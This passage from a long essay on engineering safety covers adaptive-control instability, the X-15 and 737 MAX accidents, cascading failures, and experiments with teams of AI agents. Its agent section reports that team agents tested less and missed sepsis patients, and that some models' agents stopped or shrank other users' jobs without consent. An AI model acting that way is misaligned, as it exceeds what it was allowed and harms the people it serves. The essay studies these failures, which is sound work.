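The same arithmetic applies to run-time monitors, but it counts emergencies instead of hours. Lockheed Martin credits the F-16's ground-collision system with saving 13 pilots. If pilots needed the system only those 13 times, the record would put an upper limit of about 21 per cent on its failure probability. Confirming the Air Force laboratory's estimate that the system prevents 98 per cent of such crashes would take about 150 successes in a row.

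Suppose a driving system makes a dangerous mistake once in 100,000 hours, and a monitor with a fallback has to reduce that rate to 10⁻⁹ per hour. The monitor can then miss at most one mistake in 10,000, and to demonstrate this it has to catch 30,000 in a row. At one mistake every 100,000 hours, that takes three billion hours, as long as testing the whole system without considering the monitor separately.

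Engineers can avoid this problem by staging the emergencies themselves, because a monitor is the kind of rarely used system that Butler and Finelli found easier to test. Thirty thousand staged emergencies are feasible in a simulator, but they count as evidence only if they resemble the mistakes the driving system will make, including those its designers have not foreseen.

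## How feedback and adaptation fail

Testing a monitor in thirty thousand staged emergencies would measure how often it catches the mistakes its testers thought of, but not whether its own corrections can cause an accident. Åström (2020) notes in *Feedback Fundamentals* that feedback, along with its good properties, may make a system unstable and feeds measurement noise into it. The most damaging examples of both problems come from control engineers, who have had the most reason to look for them.

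### A gain that drifts

The proof for the drone's adaptive controller assumed that the designer had the right equation and lacked only the drag coefficient. *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) showed what can happen if the equation leaves out something small. Rohrs and colleagues had first reported the problem in 1982, for a wide class of adaptive algorithms.

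In their best-known example, the designer believes that the system obeys

dy/dt = −y + 2u,

where y is the output and u is the controller's command. The real system also has a fast lag, such as a motor that takes a fraction of a second to respond. The designer wants the output to follow a model, dm/dt = 3(r − m), where r is the commanded value. The controller applies

u = ar − ky

and adjusts its two gains, a and k, using the tracking error e = y − m:

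da/dt = −γer and dk/dt = γey.

If the designer's equation were right, the ideal gains would be a = 1.5 and k = 1, and any larger k would be safe too. With the lag, the system starts to oscillate at about 2.6 cycles a second when k reaches 17, and the oscillation grows if k is any higher.

The gain k should be 1, far below its limit of 17, but a ripple in the sensor signal can slowly raise it. Suppose the command is a constant 2 and the sensor adds a ripple of 0.5 at that same frequency. The average output is right whenever a = k + 0.5, so both gains can rise together without causing an error in the average. The ripple appears in both e and y, so their product contains the square of the ripple, which is never negative. This gradually increases k, and a rises with it.

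As k approaches 17, the loop amplifies the ripple, which speeds up the drift. With γ at 1, a rough calculation gives 44 seconds for k to climb from 1 to 5 and about 32 more to reach 17. The average output stays within about 3 per cent of the command for the first 40 seconds, so an engineer who checked only the average would think the controller was working.

Researchers responded by changing the update law. One change, the dead zone, stops adaptation while the error is smaller than the expected noise. Another, leakage, continually pulls the gains towards zero. In the example, a leak of 5 per cent a second holds k at about 1.2. But without any ripple, the leak lowers k to −0.25, and the system then responds six times more slowly than the designer wanted. A disturbance that pushed k past about 11 would also still start the runaway.

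A third change, projection, keeps each gain within a range that the designer has declared safe. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues used a form of it in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control* to prove robustness to unmodelled dynamics. Their proof, which took decades to reach, covers linear systems that do not change over time and whose whole state the controller can measure. According to the MIT thesis *Robust adaptive control in the presence of unmodeled dynamics*, researchers had laid the foundations in the early 1980s, but stability margins that engineers could use in practice remained an open problem.

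All these repairs use something the designer knows before operation, such as the size of the noise or the range of safe gains, but that knowledge does not have to be a probability. An engineer can also leave the adaptive controller unchanged and add a Simplex monitor, whose guarantee does not depend on what the controller does. But the monitor uses a model to predict the system's next state, and a designer who overlooked the lag when designing the controller may have left it out of that model too.

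### The X-15

Before these proofs existed, an adaptive controller, Honeywell's MH-96, flew on one of the three X-15s, rocket planes that NASA used for research at the edge of space. The effect of a control surface changes enormously between thick and thin air, so a fixed gain is a compromise. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, explain that the MH-96 kept its gains as high as it could by measuring oscillations in its output around half a cycle a second, lowering the gain when they grew too large, and otherwise raising it. Pilots generally rated this aircraft as good as or better than the two with fixed gains, especially during re-entry.

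The X-15 broke up on 15 November 1967, on the aircraft's 65th flight, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes this as the only aerospace accident to have killed the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. The table follows the timeline in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* (Barshi, Statler and Orr), and the last column sorts that paper's findings by where the failure lay.

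| Minutes and seconds after launch | Event | Where the failure lay |
|---|---|---|
| 1:00 | The motor of a wingtip experiment starts arcing and disturbs the electrical system for nearly three minutes | Equipment that nobody had tested for flight conditions |
| 1:27 | With malfunction lights on, Adams switches his main attitude display to a rarely used mode | Instruments, with no reliable backup |
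| 1:33 to 1:53 | He rocks the wings further than planned, and the nose starts drifting to the right | Pilot, with unreliable controls |
| 2:58 | He takes direct control of the small steering rockets, does not correct the drift, and leaves the MH-96 on | Pilot and display |
| 3:18 | Ground control tells him he is in "real good shape" | Ground control |
| 3:54 | He reports a spin | |
| 4:30 | Out of the spin but diving upside down, the aircraft's control surfaces start swinging as fast as they can move | Adaptive controller |
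| 4:47 | The aircraft starts to break up | |

The adaptive controller therefore contributed most clearly in the last 17 seconds. Barshi and colleagues conclude that the loads from the oscillating control surfaces destroyed the aircraft. Engineers already knew that the MH-96 tended to oscillate at or near its maximum gain. The surfaces could move at only 26 degrees a second, and a surface at its speed limit lags behind its commands, which tends to feed an oscillation. Dydek (2007) simulated the accident in *Guaranteed Margins and Performance for an Adaptive Flight Control System* and found that the oscillations also kept the gain changer from setting the gain correctly.

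Adams was supposed to switch off the MH-96 when he took direct control, and the evidence indicates that he forgot. If he had remembered, the oscillation would probably not have happened. He also seems to have read the display as though it were in its usual mode. During the electrical disturbance, he very likely could not tell that he had no reliable control of the aircraft.

Dydek and colleagues attribute more of the accident to the controller. They had no flight recording and reconstructed the events from the radio transcript. In their simulation, one of the two surfaces that controlled both pitch and roll suddenly lost 80 per cent of its effect. The simulated aircraft drifted to the right, paused at about 15 degrees, went into a spinning dive and developed the oscillation, without a pilot misreading anything. The simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing-rocking or the recovery from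 the spin. It shows that such a fault could have been enough to cause most of the accident, but it is weak evidence that the fault occurred, because the 80 per cent loss was an assumption about what the electrical disturbance did.

They then replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller that had a stability proof and accounted for how far the control surfaces could move. It survived the same fault and completed the manoeuvre. Their paper concludes that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with today's controllers. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010) returns to the accident with a controller of the same type.

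That goes well beyond the evidence. The new controller's equations represent a fault as a loss of control effectiveness, and the simulation introduced that same kind of fault. This shows that the controller handles a fault its designers had modeled. The test did not include the misleading display, the interrupted electricity or the reassurance from the ground.

The people monitoring the flight did no better than the software. The telemetry became erratic one minute after launch, and during the wing-rocking a member of the ground team reported that Adams was having a control problem. Ground control had nearly three minutes between the first sign of malfunction and the spin. Barshi and colleagues think the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had called off the mission once the signs were clear.

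### Suppressing one disturbance amplifies another

Even a controller with a correct model and good sensors cannot suppress every disturbance. Gunter Stein's lecture *Respect the Unstable* (1989) centres on this limit.

Disturbances come at different frequencies. A change in wind may push an aircraft slowly for a minute, while turbulence shakes it several times a second. At each frequency ω, feedback multiplies the effect of a disturbance by a factor |S(jω)|, which engineers call the sensitivity. A factor of 0.1 means that the controller removes 90 per cent of the disturbance, and a factor of 2 means that it doubles it. In 1945 Hendrik Bode published a theorem about feedback amplifiers which, in its modern form, is

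∫ ln|S(jω)| dω = π × (sum of the real parts of the unstable poles),

where the integral runs over all frequencies from zero to infinity. An unstable pole is a rate at which the system would run away without control. If there are none, the right side is zero, so any suppression (a negative logarithm) at some frequencies requires an equal amount of amplification at others. If the system is unstable, the amplification has to be larger than the suppression.

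The theorem holds for a linear loop that has one measurement and one command and whose properties do not change over time. The controller must stabilise the system, and the loop's response must fade quickly enough at high frequencies. Physical machines meet the last condition because their parts cannot move infinitely fast.

A late correction shows why this trade-off exists. If a disturbance takes a minute to build up, a correction that comes a tenth of a second late still opposes it. If the disturbance reverses every tenth of a second, the same correction arrives after the disturbance has changed direction and adds to it. A stronger controller therefore suppresses the slow disturbance better but makes the fast one worse.

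Stein called the conserved quantity "dirt" and compared the designer to a ditch digger, who can only move it somewhere else. Stein argues that engineers can predict a machine's response only up to some frequency, its available bandwidth, and have to put nearly all the amplification below that. They therefore can't spread the dirt over an infinite range of frequencies in a layer too thin to matter.

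Suppose the available bandwidth is 40 radians a second and the designer wants to suppress disturbances evenly between 0 and 10. The amplification has to fit between 10 and 40. Spread evenly, it comes to:

| Disturbances below 10 radians a second | Amplification above, stable system | Amplification above, unstable pole at 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Cut to a half | 1.3 times | 2.4 times |
| Cut to a tenth | 2.2 times | 4.0 times |

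The case in the last column resembles the X-29, an experimental American aircraft with forward-swept wings. At some speeds it had an unstable pole at 6 radians a second, which made it about as hard to fly by hand as balancing a 30-centimetre stick. Bending of the fuselage limited control to frequencies below about 40 radians a second, and the computers, which updated their commands 80 times a second, imposed a similar limit. Stein calculated that no controller could keep the worst amplification below about 1.75, even if it only had to perform well up to 3 radians a second.

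That was too high to meet the military's stability margin requirements. Several design teams had used modern software that hid the limit, and they recognised it only late in the project. The aircraft flew because the authorities relaxed the specification. Flight tests then matched the curve Stein had derived from the integral.

Stable systems have the same problem in a milder form. In *What's New is What's Old*, Ruth, Lebsock and Dennehy compared controllers for a satellite's reaction wheel, a spinning wheel that turns the satellite. Raising the controller's bandwidth from 0.5 to 1.5 times its nominal value suppressed slow disturbances better, but the worst amplification rose from 1.34 to 3.29, mostly at one to two radians a second. They advise that the best pointing may come from a controller slower than the fastest one the usual stability margins would allow.

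An engineer can often make this trade-off acceptable by putting the amplification at frequencies where few disturbances occur. Also, Bode's integral applies only to corrections based on the measured deviation. A car whose camera detects a bump ahead can soften its suspension before the wheel reaches the bump, without causing matching amplification at other frequencies. This anticipation requires a model of how the bump will affect the car.

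The theorem applies only to linear feedback loops with constant properties, so it does not cover the broad strategy of monitoring, such as a regulator shrinking a fleet.

### Corrections that come too late

For a correction to prevent harm, detecting the problem, deciding what to do and doing it must together take less time than the system has left:

detection + decision + action < time available.

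The time available ends before the harm itself, at the last moment when the correction would still work. For an unstable system it depends on how far the controls can move. A deviation x that grows at a rate p reaches x × exp(pT) after a delay T. If the controls can recover only from deviations below some limit L, the delay must be shorter than

T = ln(L/x) ÷ p.

The X-29's deviations could grow exponentially at a rate of 6 per second. If its sensors detected one at a tenth of the limit, the controller would have 0.38 seconds before the deviation reached the limit. Detecting it at half that size would add only 0.12 seconds and cause more false alarms.

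The first row in the table assumes this case. The braking example uses the dry road and the half-second delay from the earlier calculation, and the Thames example uses the formula for when to start building.

| Danger | Response | Time needed | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-29 starts to pitch up | Computer moves the control surfaces | about 0.06 seconds | 0.38 seconds |
| The same | Surprised pilot takes over | 1 second or more | 0.38 seconds |
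| Obstacle 60 metres ahead of a car at 72 km/h | Automatic brakes | 0.5 seconds | 1.3 seconds |
| The same | Remote operator | several seconds | 1.3 seconds |
| Electrical disturbance on the X-15 | Ground control calls off the mission | seconds, once somebody decides | nearly 3 minutes before the spin |
| Sea 15 centimetres below the defences' limit, rising 15 millimetres a year | New barrier | 30 years | 10 years |

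A correction can come too late even when the danger develops slowly. The Thames planners could act too late by a wider margin than a car's brakes could. On the X-15, the action would have taken moments, but nobody decided to take it.

Limits on how fast the control surfaces can move also reduce the time available. A prototype of the Swedish Gripen fighter, which was about half as unstable as the X-29, crashed on landing in February 1989. The official investigation was unfinished when Stein lectured, but press reports said the hardware had worked and blamed control laws that became unstable when the surfaces reached their maximum speed. In *Adaptive Flight Control in the Presence of Limits on Magnitude and Rate*, Gaudio, Annaswamy and colleagues (2019) found by simulation that earlier adaptive designs with stability proofs also become unstable under such limits. They proved that a controller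 that accounts for both kinds of limit keeps the aircraft's state bounded.

A late correction can also do harm of its own. Suppose a controller pushes back in proportion to a deviation it measured some time T ago:

dx/dt = −k × x(t − T).

The deviation dies away only if the correction rate k times the delay T is less than π/2, or about 1.57. Above that, the controller keeps correcting deviations that have already gone, so it overshoots and the swings grow. An operations team whose data are two days old could therefore make a problem worse by correcting it at a rate above about 0.79 a day.

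Designers can give a system more time to respond by limiting its speed. A car at 36 km/h needs about 13 metres to stop on the dry road, including the delay, so it has 4.7 seconds to respond to the obstacle 60 metres away. Restricting a robotaxi to slow streets gives it more time in the same way.

Somebody still has to predict, before the car drives, how much time there will be to respond. This prediction concerns how fast the harm develops, rather than how often it starts, as in a PRA. For brakes, aircraft and tides, engineers can work out the speed from physics they know well, which is an advantage over guessing the frequency of a rare event.

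### The 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had a system called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the aircraft seemed close to a stall. It relied on the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The aircraft had two sensors to measure this angle, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

On 29 October 2018, the sensor in use on a Lion Air flight read about 21 degrees too high, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The pilots kept countering it but eventually lost control, and the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, a false reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, and another 157 people died.

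MCAS did what its designers had specified on both flights. Its feedback loop was fast, its commands reached the tail, and its rule was correct for an aircraft actually about to stall. More control of the same kind would not have helped, because a controller acts on its measurements and MCAS's were wrong.

The estimate made before the aircraft entered service was wrong too. Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as a major failure, the least serious of the three classes in the FAA's probability targets described earlier. A single fault is allowed to cause a major failure but not a catastrophic one, so the rating let MCAS depend on one sensor. Boeing justified the rating by assuming that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it promptly. The official guidance assumed they would respond within about four seconds.

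A committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. The US National Transportation Safety Board had found in 2019 that Boeing tested how pilots reacted to the nose-down movement but did not simulate the failed sensor that might cause it. On the accident flights, the failed sensor also set off a stall warning and alerts about speed and altitude, so the crews had several apparent emergencies to deal with at once.

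Monitoring also failed after the aircraft entered service. The Lion Air aircraft had the same fault the night before the crash. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit helped the crew work out that they should cut power to the motor MCAS was using, and they completed the flight. Resilience engineers would consider this a strong example of people rescuing a situation, but the crew's report left out important details, and the aircraft flew again the next morning.

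After the crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix there could be about 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the fleet. The agency reminded pilots of the procedure and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. The authorities had detected the problem and chosen a correction, but the second crash came four and a half months after the first, before the new software was ready.

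Each side can explain the accidents. In a fault tree, a single sensor that can cause a crash is a cut set with one member, and a PRA analyst would want to remove it. Leveson would say that MCAS acted on false information about the aircraft and that its command was one of her four types of unsafe control action. Both explanations are sound, but neither method would have helped if the analysts had still assumed that pilots respond in four seconds. That assumption would have made the branch look safe in a fault tree and the pilots look like an adequate control in a control analysis.

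Boeing's revised MCAS compares both sensors and stays off if their readings differ too much. Comparing two sensors cannot show which one is wrong, but MCAS can simply stay off because pilots can fly the aircraft safely without it. A system that must keep working needs a majority of working channels, so it must have 2f + 1 channels to survive f failures.

Adaptation makes such voting harder. Stein describes redundant computers that each adjust their parameters using their own noisy sensor. The differences between them behave like a random walk and will eventually exceed any threshold, so the voting logic will reject a healthy channel. Engineers can keep the computers identical by making them exchange data, but then they share any design error, and voting cannot detect it. The X-29 therefore carried three simple analogue backup channels beside its three digital ones.

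### Proving that an adaptive system is safe

Engineers certify an ordinary flight controller using its gain margin and phase margin, which measure how much stronger or later its corrections could become before the aircraft became unstable. Both margins apply to linear controllers, but an adaptive controller is deliberately nonlinear while it adapts. When its parameters settle under a constant command, it becomes linear and the margins apply again. But Dydek points out that it adapts most during demanding manoeuvres, when large disturbances are more likely. He says the main practical obstacle to using adaptive controllers in aerospace is that engineers cannot show by analysis that their margins are adequate. His thesis calculates substitute margins numerically.

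*Uncertainty in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Hezavehi, Weyns and colleagues, 2021) surveyed researchers who design programs that monitor themselves and change their own configuration, for example to keep a service reliable when conditions change. The first stage had 54 participants and the second had 51. More than 70 per cent thought engineers could build such systems to cope with changes nobody had anticipated. Yet the survey also identified open challenges in dealing with uncertainty, especially in systems with safety-critical requirements.

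The two findings are compatible, since a system may cope with a surprise even if nobody could have shown beforehand that it would. The participants all worked on self-adaptation, so they may well be too optimistic about what it can do, but they had much less reason to exaggerate the problems that remain.

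## What coupling does to risk estimates and to control

The controllers on the X-15 and the 737 MAX each acted on a single aircraft. A power grid, a fleet of robotaxis or a team of AI agents has many controllers, and each one changes the conditions the others work in. Critics of PRA often say that this dependence ruins its estimates, because the analyst would have to know about every connection, but it can also make a set of good controllers fail in much the same way.

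### Accidents that Perrow calls normal

Charles Perrow developed his theory of accidents after Three Mile Island and set it out in *Normal Accidents* (1984). In systems with what he calls interactive complexity, parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned and operators cannot easily see. If such a system is also tightly coupled, the effects spread before anyone understands them. Either property alone is less dangerous. A university is complex, but a mistake in one department may take months to affect another. Perrow concludes that some accidents are unavoidable in systems with both properties. He calls these accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, not because they are frequent.

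He also argues that adding protections can make a system less safe. Ten parts form 45 pairs that might interact and twenty parts form 190, so a new safety device might interact with every part already there. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Scott Sagan, who studied near-accidents with American nuclear weapons, reports in *Limits of safety* that redundant safety devices often produce hidden common-mode failures, also called common-cause failures.

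Suppose a plant has f accidents a year, and a new device stops all but a share m of them but causes g new ones. The device makes the plant safer only if

g < (1 − m)f.

If accidents happen once in 1,000 years and the device stops nine in ten, it must cause fewer than 0.9 new accidents in 1,000 years to reduce the total. An analyst who has not thought of the new accidents will set their rate, g, at zero, and will then always calculate that adding the device makes the system safer.

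Perrow concluded that nobody should build such systems if their accidents would be catastrophic. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, accept his case against redundancy but object that redundancy is the only engineering remedy he considers. Designers can also remove a hazard, simplify the system or loosen its connections. They can prepare for accidents without listing every possible cause, as when they equip a ship with lifeboats. Perrow's theory is also hard to test, because a plant that has never had an accident does not contradict it.

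### The reply from the aircraft carriers

Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, responded to Perrow by describing organisations that seemed to do what he thought impossible. Their main example was the US Navy's aircraft carriers, where young crews launch and land jets on a crowded deck and almost the whole crew changes every 40 months or so. The researchers credited the carriers' good record to constant retraining and flexible authority. Even the lowest-ranked sailor on deck was obliged to halt flight operations on seeing a danger, and would not be punished for being wrong. When one carrier cut its preparation by two weeks to save money, the researchers saw the risks rise.

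Dulac and colleagues think these examples support Perrow instead. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately loosened the coupling. The designers divided the sky into sectors, limited the contact between them and kept aircraft far enough apart that a controller has time to correct a mistake. A carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its aircraft. Dulac and colleagues add that carrier landings have a higher accident rate than many other dangerous activities. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later book on this research, notes that the original studies covered parts of organisations that may not represent the whole.

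I think Dulac and colleagues have the better of this exchange.

The sailor's authority to stop the flights keeps people safe only because the aircraft in the air have enough fuel to wait or somewhere else to land.

### The same gap on both sides

Suppose five power lines each carry 85 per cent of their capacity, and each has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a given month. An analyst who treats them as independent puts the chance of losing all five at one in ten billion. But if one line fails, the other four must each carry 106 per cent of their capacity, and their protective switches disconnect them. The chance of losing all five is therefore the chance that at least one fails, which is about 5 per cent.

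Each switch correctly protects its own line from overheating, but together the switches black out the city. Unlike the common-cause failures in the pump example, one failure here causes the next. An analyst can include the overload in the model, and an engineer can coordinate the switches, but both must first know about the connection.

Even when they know about it, small errors matter a great deal. If each failure causes R further failures on average, one initial failure leads to a total of

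1 + R + R² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − R)

failures, provided R is below one. That makes 10 failures if R is 0.9 and 100 if R is 0.99. An analyst who underestimates R by about a tenth can therefore underestimate the damage tenfold.

### Five seconds in Chicago

On 6 May 2010, with share prices already falling, a fund company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* lists the official findings by staff of the American futures and securities regulators. They found that the company's program aimed to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

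High-speed trading programs bought some of the contracts and passed them rapidly back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded about 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This raised the volume without bringing in real buyers, and the higher volume made the fund company's program sell faster. FIA's *Special report CFTC and SEC hold first meeting joint advisory committee* puts volume in the worst half hour at ten times the average. The company finished selling in about 20 minutes. An earlier sale of the same size had taken more than five hours, so a risk estimate based on it would have been badly wrong.

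At 2:45 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the futures for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and then recovered. The exchange did not need to estimate how often selling programs run out of control, or even to know that this one existed, so the pause is good evidence for the monitoring side.

Other pauses that afternoon did harm. Many firms' trading programs stopped automatically when prices moved sharply, which protected each firm but left few buyers for individual shares. More than 20,000 trades were made at prices at least 60 per cent away from those of a few minutes earlier, some at a penny a share and some at $100,000. Euromoney's *FX comment* reports a similar complaint about the New York Stock Exchange, which slowed trading when other exchanges did not, though this was not listed as a dominant cause in the final findings.

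The five-second pause also worked under favorable conditions in one respect, since no sudden news justified such a fall. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, members of the regulators' advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but could be too short after a major news event.

### Seven thousand dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that 130,000 customers lost power at one point and that Waymo's cars stopped in the middle of streets. The cars' software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes requests confirmation before proceeding. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), but a spike in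 requests created a backlog. Some cars added to the congestion while they waited for a response.

A hypothetical example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose 1,000 cars each have a 1 per cent chance of asking for help in any minute, and the staff can answer 40 requests a minute. On average, about ten requests arrive each minute, and if they are independent, the chance of more than 40 in a minute is below one in a trillion. But suppose a power cut raises requests to 60 a minute. The backlog then grows by 20 a minute, so after half an hour 600 cars are waiting, and the last will wait 15 minutes.

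Asking for help when in doubt is a sensible rule for one car. Stanford CIS, a research centre on law and technology, observed that some robotaxis were blocking others, and that someone might have to move them in a particular order. It suggested this is difficult for a company that treats each vehicle as independent. Stopping, the usual fallback, also becomes less safe as more cars do it. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) points out that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks, and that hundreds of frozen cars could block emergency services after an earthquake or fire.

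The case gives little support to either side. A power cut in a large city is easy to foresee, and an analyst who asked what would happen if every car needed help at once could have found the problem without estimating any probabilities. Monitoring had been falsely reassuring, because Waymo's confirmation rule had worked in smaller outages. The company later adapted by giving the cars information about regional power cuts, so that they could cross junctions with dead traffic lights more decisively. That should shorten the queue, but it also relies more on the cars' own decisions.

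### A database that lost its address

Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), rents computing to other companies. Its outage on 19 and 20 October 2025 began in the software that keeps the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a Planner, which regularly drew up plans for directing traffic, and three copies of an Enactor, which put the plans into effect. AWS ran three independent copies so that updates would continue if one failed. The failure then took four steps:

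1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, started to apply it and became unusually slow.
2. A second Enactor applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones.
3. The slow Enactor, relying on a check that was now out of date, replaced the newer plan with its old one.
4. The second Enactor deleted that old plan, and every address for the database in the region went with it.

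The deletion also left the system in a state that no Enactor could repair, so engineers had to fix it by hand. This is close to what Perrow describes. Each Enactor followed its rules, but the accident could not have happened with only one, so the redundancy that protected AWS against one kind of failure also made this one possible.

Customers could reach the database again within three hours, but the whole disruption lasted more than fourteen. The software that manages AWS's physical servers has to renew a temporary claim, or lease, on each one. Many leases expired during the database failure, and renewing them took so long that the attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this, and engineers eventually limited the incoming work and restarted machines.

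Later, health checks began testing new servers before their network connections were ready. The checks alternately failed and passed, and automatic failover took healthy capacity out of service. Engineers restored that capacity by turning off automatic failover.

An analyst who knew the exact probability of the original fault, but counted only the database failure, would have predicted about a fifth of the actual disruption. The outage doesn't support relying on automatic control either, since automatic control started it and helped prolong it. People ended it by watching what was happening and improvising, as resilience engineers would expect.

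### Teams of AI agents

Researchers can use AI agents to study coupling experimentally, by giving the same task to one agent or to many and repeating it. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Anthropic model. In one task, the agents had to write software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers ran each set-up about 30 times with each of five models.

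The agents had to catch at least 95 per cent of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient, but no program could do both. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and the budget covered treatment for only 14, so a program that kept to it would miss at least half the cases. The safety score was the share of sepsis cases caught.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the team scored 59 percentage points lower than the single agent, which means missing 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients. The gap was 35 or 36 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group does less because the problem seems to be someone else's. Agents in teams tested the complete program less often, so they less often discovered that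 it missed patients. When they did discover this, they tried to fix it less often.

The table gives the estimated improvement over the ordinary team across all five models, and how much of it those three behaviours explain.

| Set-up | Improvement in safety score | Share explained by testing, discovering and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 13 points, not statistically significant | 74% |
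| Team with a written safety specification | 15 points | 6% |
| Team with one agent in charge of safety | 26 points | 76% |
| Team with both the specification and the safety lead | 32 points | 62% |

Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help. Telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system did not reliably help either. This is roughly the rule that Rochlin and colleagues admired on aircraft carriers. The safety lead had the same duty but did not share it with seven others.

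The explanation is less certain than the gap because it rests on statistical associations and on another AI model's judgements, made from the transcripts, of whether agents had tested or fixed anything. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the three behaviours explained much less, and Mythos Preview had the smallest gap there, at 3 points. A developer therefore cannot safely assume that results from a single agent, or from a team on one task, will hold for a team on another task.

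Those agents worked for the same client, but in *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) gave each user a separate agent and made the agents share a scarce resource. They compared these teams with a single coordinator serving all users, in 77 scenarios and with up to five models. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 5 when the team's agents could communicate, as a percentage of the best possible outcome.

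| What the users shared | Coordinator | Team | A remedy that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | 64% | 30% | An extra agent that directs the others and ranks jobs by value |
| A fully booked clinic's calendar | 84% | 71% | Instructions to book urgent patients the same day and act on information from any caller (95%) |
| A queue for merging software changes | 92% | 81% | A known order of priority, with the last change dropped (97%) |

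With the computing budget, larger teams did worse partly because many agents never acted. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66 per cent in teams of four to 10 per cent in teams of sixteen. Some other models' agents instead stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent several times per run.

In a fourth setting, agents placed a group order or booking, and one user had a particular request. The agent that completed the order had almost always been sent the request, but in a third to a half of cases it went ahead before the message reached its working context. Allowing only a lead agent to take the final step helped no more than repeating the run. Blocking that step until the agent had read its messages made 73 per cent of the failed Opus 5 runs succeed, compared with 46 per cent for repeating them unchanged.

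More communication does not always help either. At the clinic, Opus 5's agents did better without direct messages (81 per cent) than with them (70 per cent) in the runs that allowed the comparison, though they could still read shared patient notes. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) found a related problem in groups of nine agents choosing between services. When all nine received the same information, they tended to make similar choices and left capacity unused. In two of the models, giving the nine agents different random numbers instead of the same one markedly improved the result, although the overall share of choices going to each service stayed about the same.

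The coordinator in *Worse Together* could see every user's request, so part of its advantage came from having more information rather than from being a single agent. It would also be a single point of failure, a risk the study did not test. Paliskara and colleagues designed a different remedy for each setting after seeing what went wrong. They warn that a lead agent or extra guidance may not be available when strangers' agents interact.

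### Slack, isolation and circuit breakers

Some protections limit how far trouble spreads, whatever started it. If n power lines share a load equally and engineers keep each below

(n − 1) ÷ n

of its capacity, the rest can carry the load when any one fails. For five lines the limit is 80 per cent, and to survive two failures it is 60 per cent. Nobody has to know how often lines fail or why. The price is capacity that sits idle almost all the time, just as the space between aircraft limits how many can land in an hour.

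Isolation limits the damage from a single fault. If a company divides 10,000 servers into ten equal groups that share nothing, a fault in one group can stop at most 1,000. The average harm may not fall, because ten separate groups may have ten times as many faults. In the AWS outage, servers that were already running stayed healthy, and customers with copies of their data in other regions could still use those copies. But the regions were not completely separate. Redshift, an AWS data service, looked up user groups in Virginia, so its customers in every region lost one way of running queries.

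A circuit breaker stops or slows activity when a measurement passes a limit. If a system completes μ tasks a minute from a queue and each task expires after T minutes, any task that joins behind more than μT others will expire before its turn. At 1,000 tasks a minute with a five-minute expiry, the queue should hold no more than 5,000 tasks. AWS is introducing a similar limit, which restricts incoming work according to queue length.

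A breaker also needs a safe way to stop the system. Futures traders can wait five seconds, but a robotaxi that stops at a junction can block traffic. Waymo therefore paused its service by directing the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. The breaker must also suit the whole system, or it may remove capacity that other parts need. After the October outage, AWS decided to limit how much capacity a single load balancer can take out of service when its health checks fail.

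## When monitoring and adaptation still need a probability

Spare capacity, isolation and circuit breakers work whatever causes the problem, so they appeal to people who distrust probabilities. But they all cost money, so somebody has to decide which parts of a system get them first. The Norwegian risk analyst Terje Aven argues that making this decision well requires some judgement of risk. If he is right, even a safety case built on monitoring and adaptation needs probabilities in some places, though they may not have to be exact.

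### Where to build resilience

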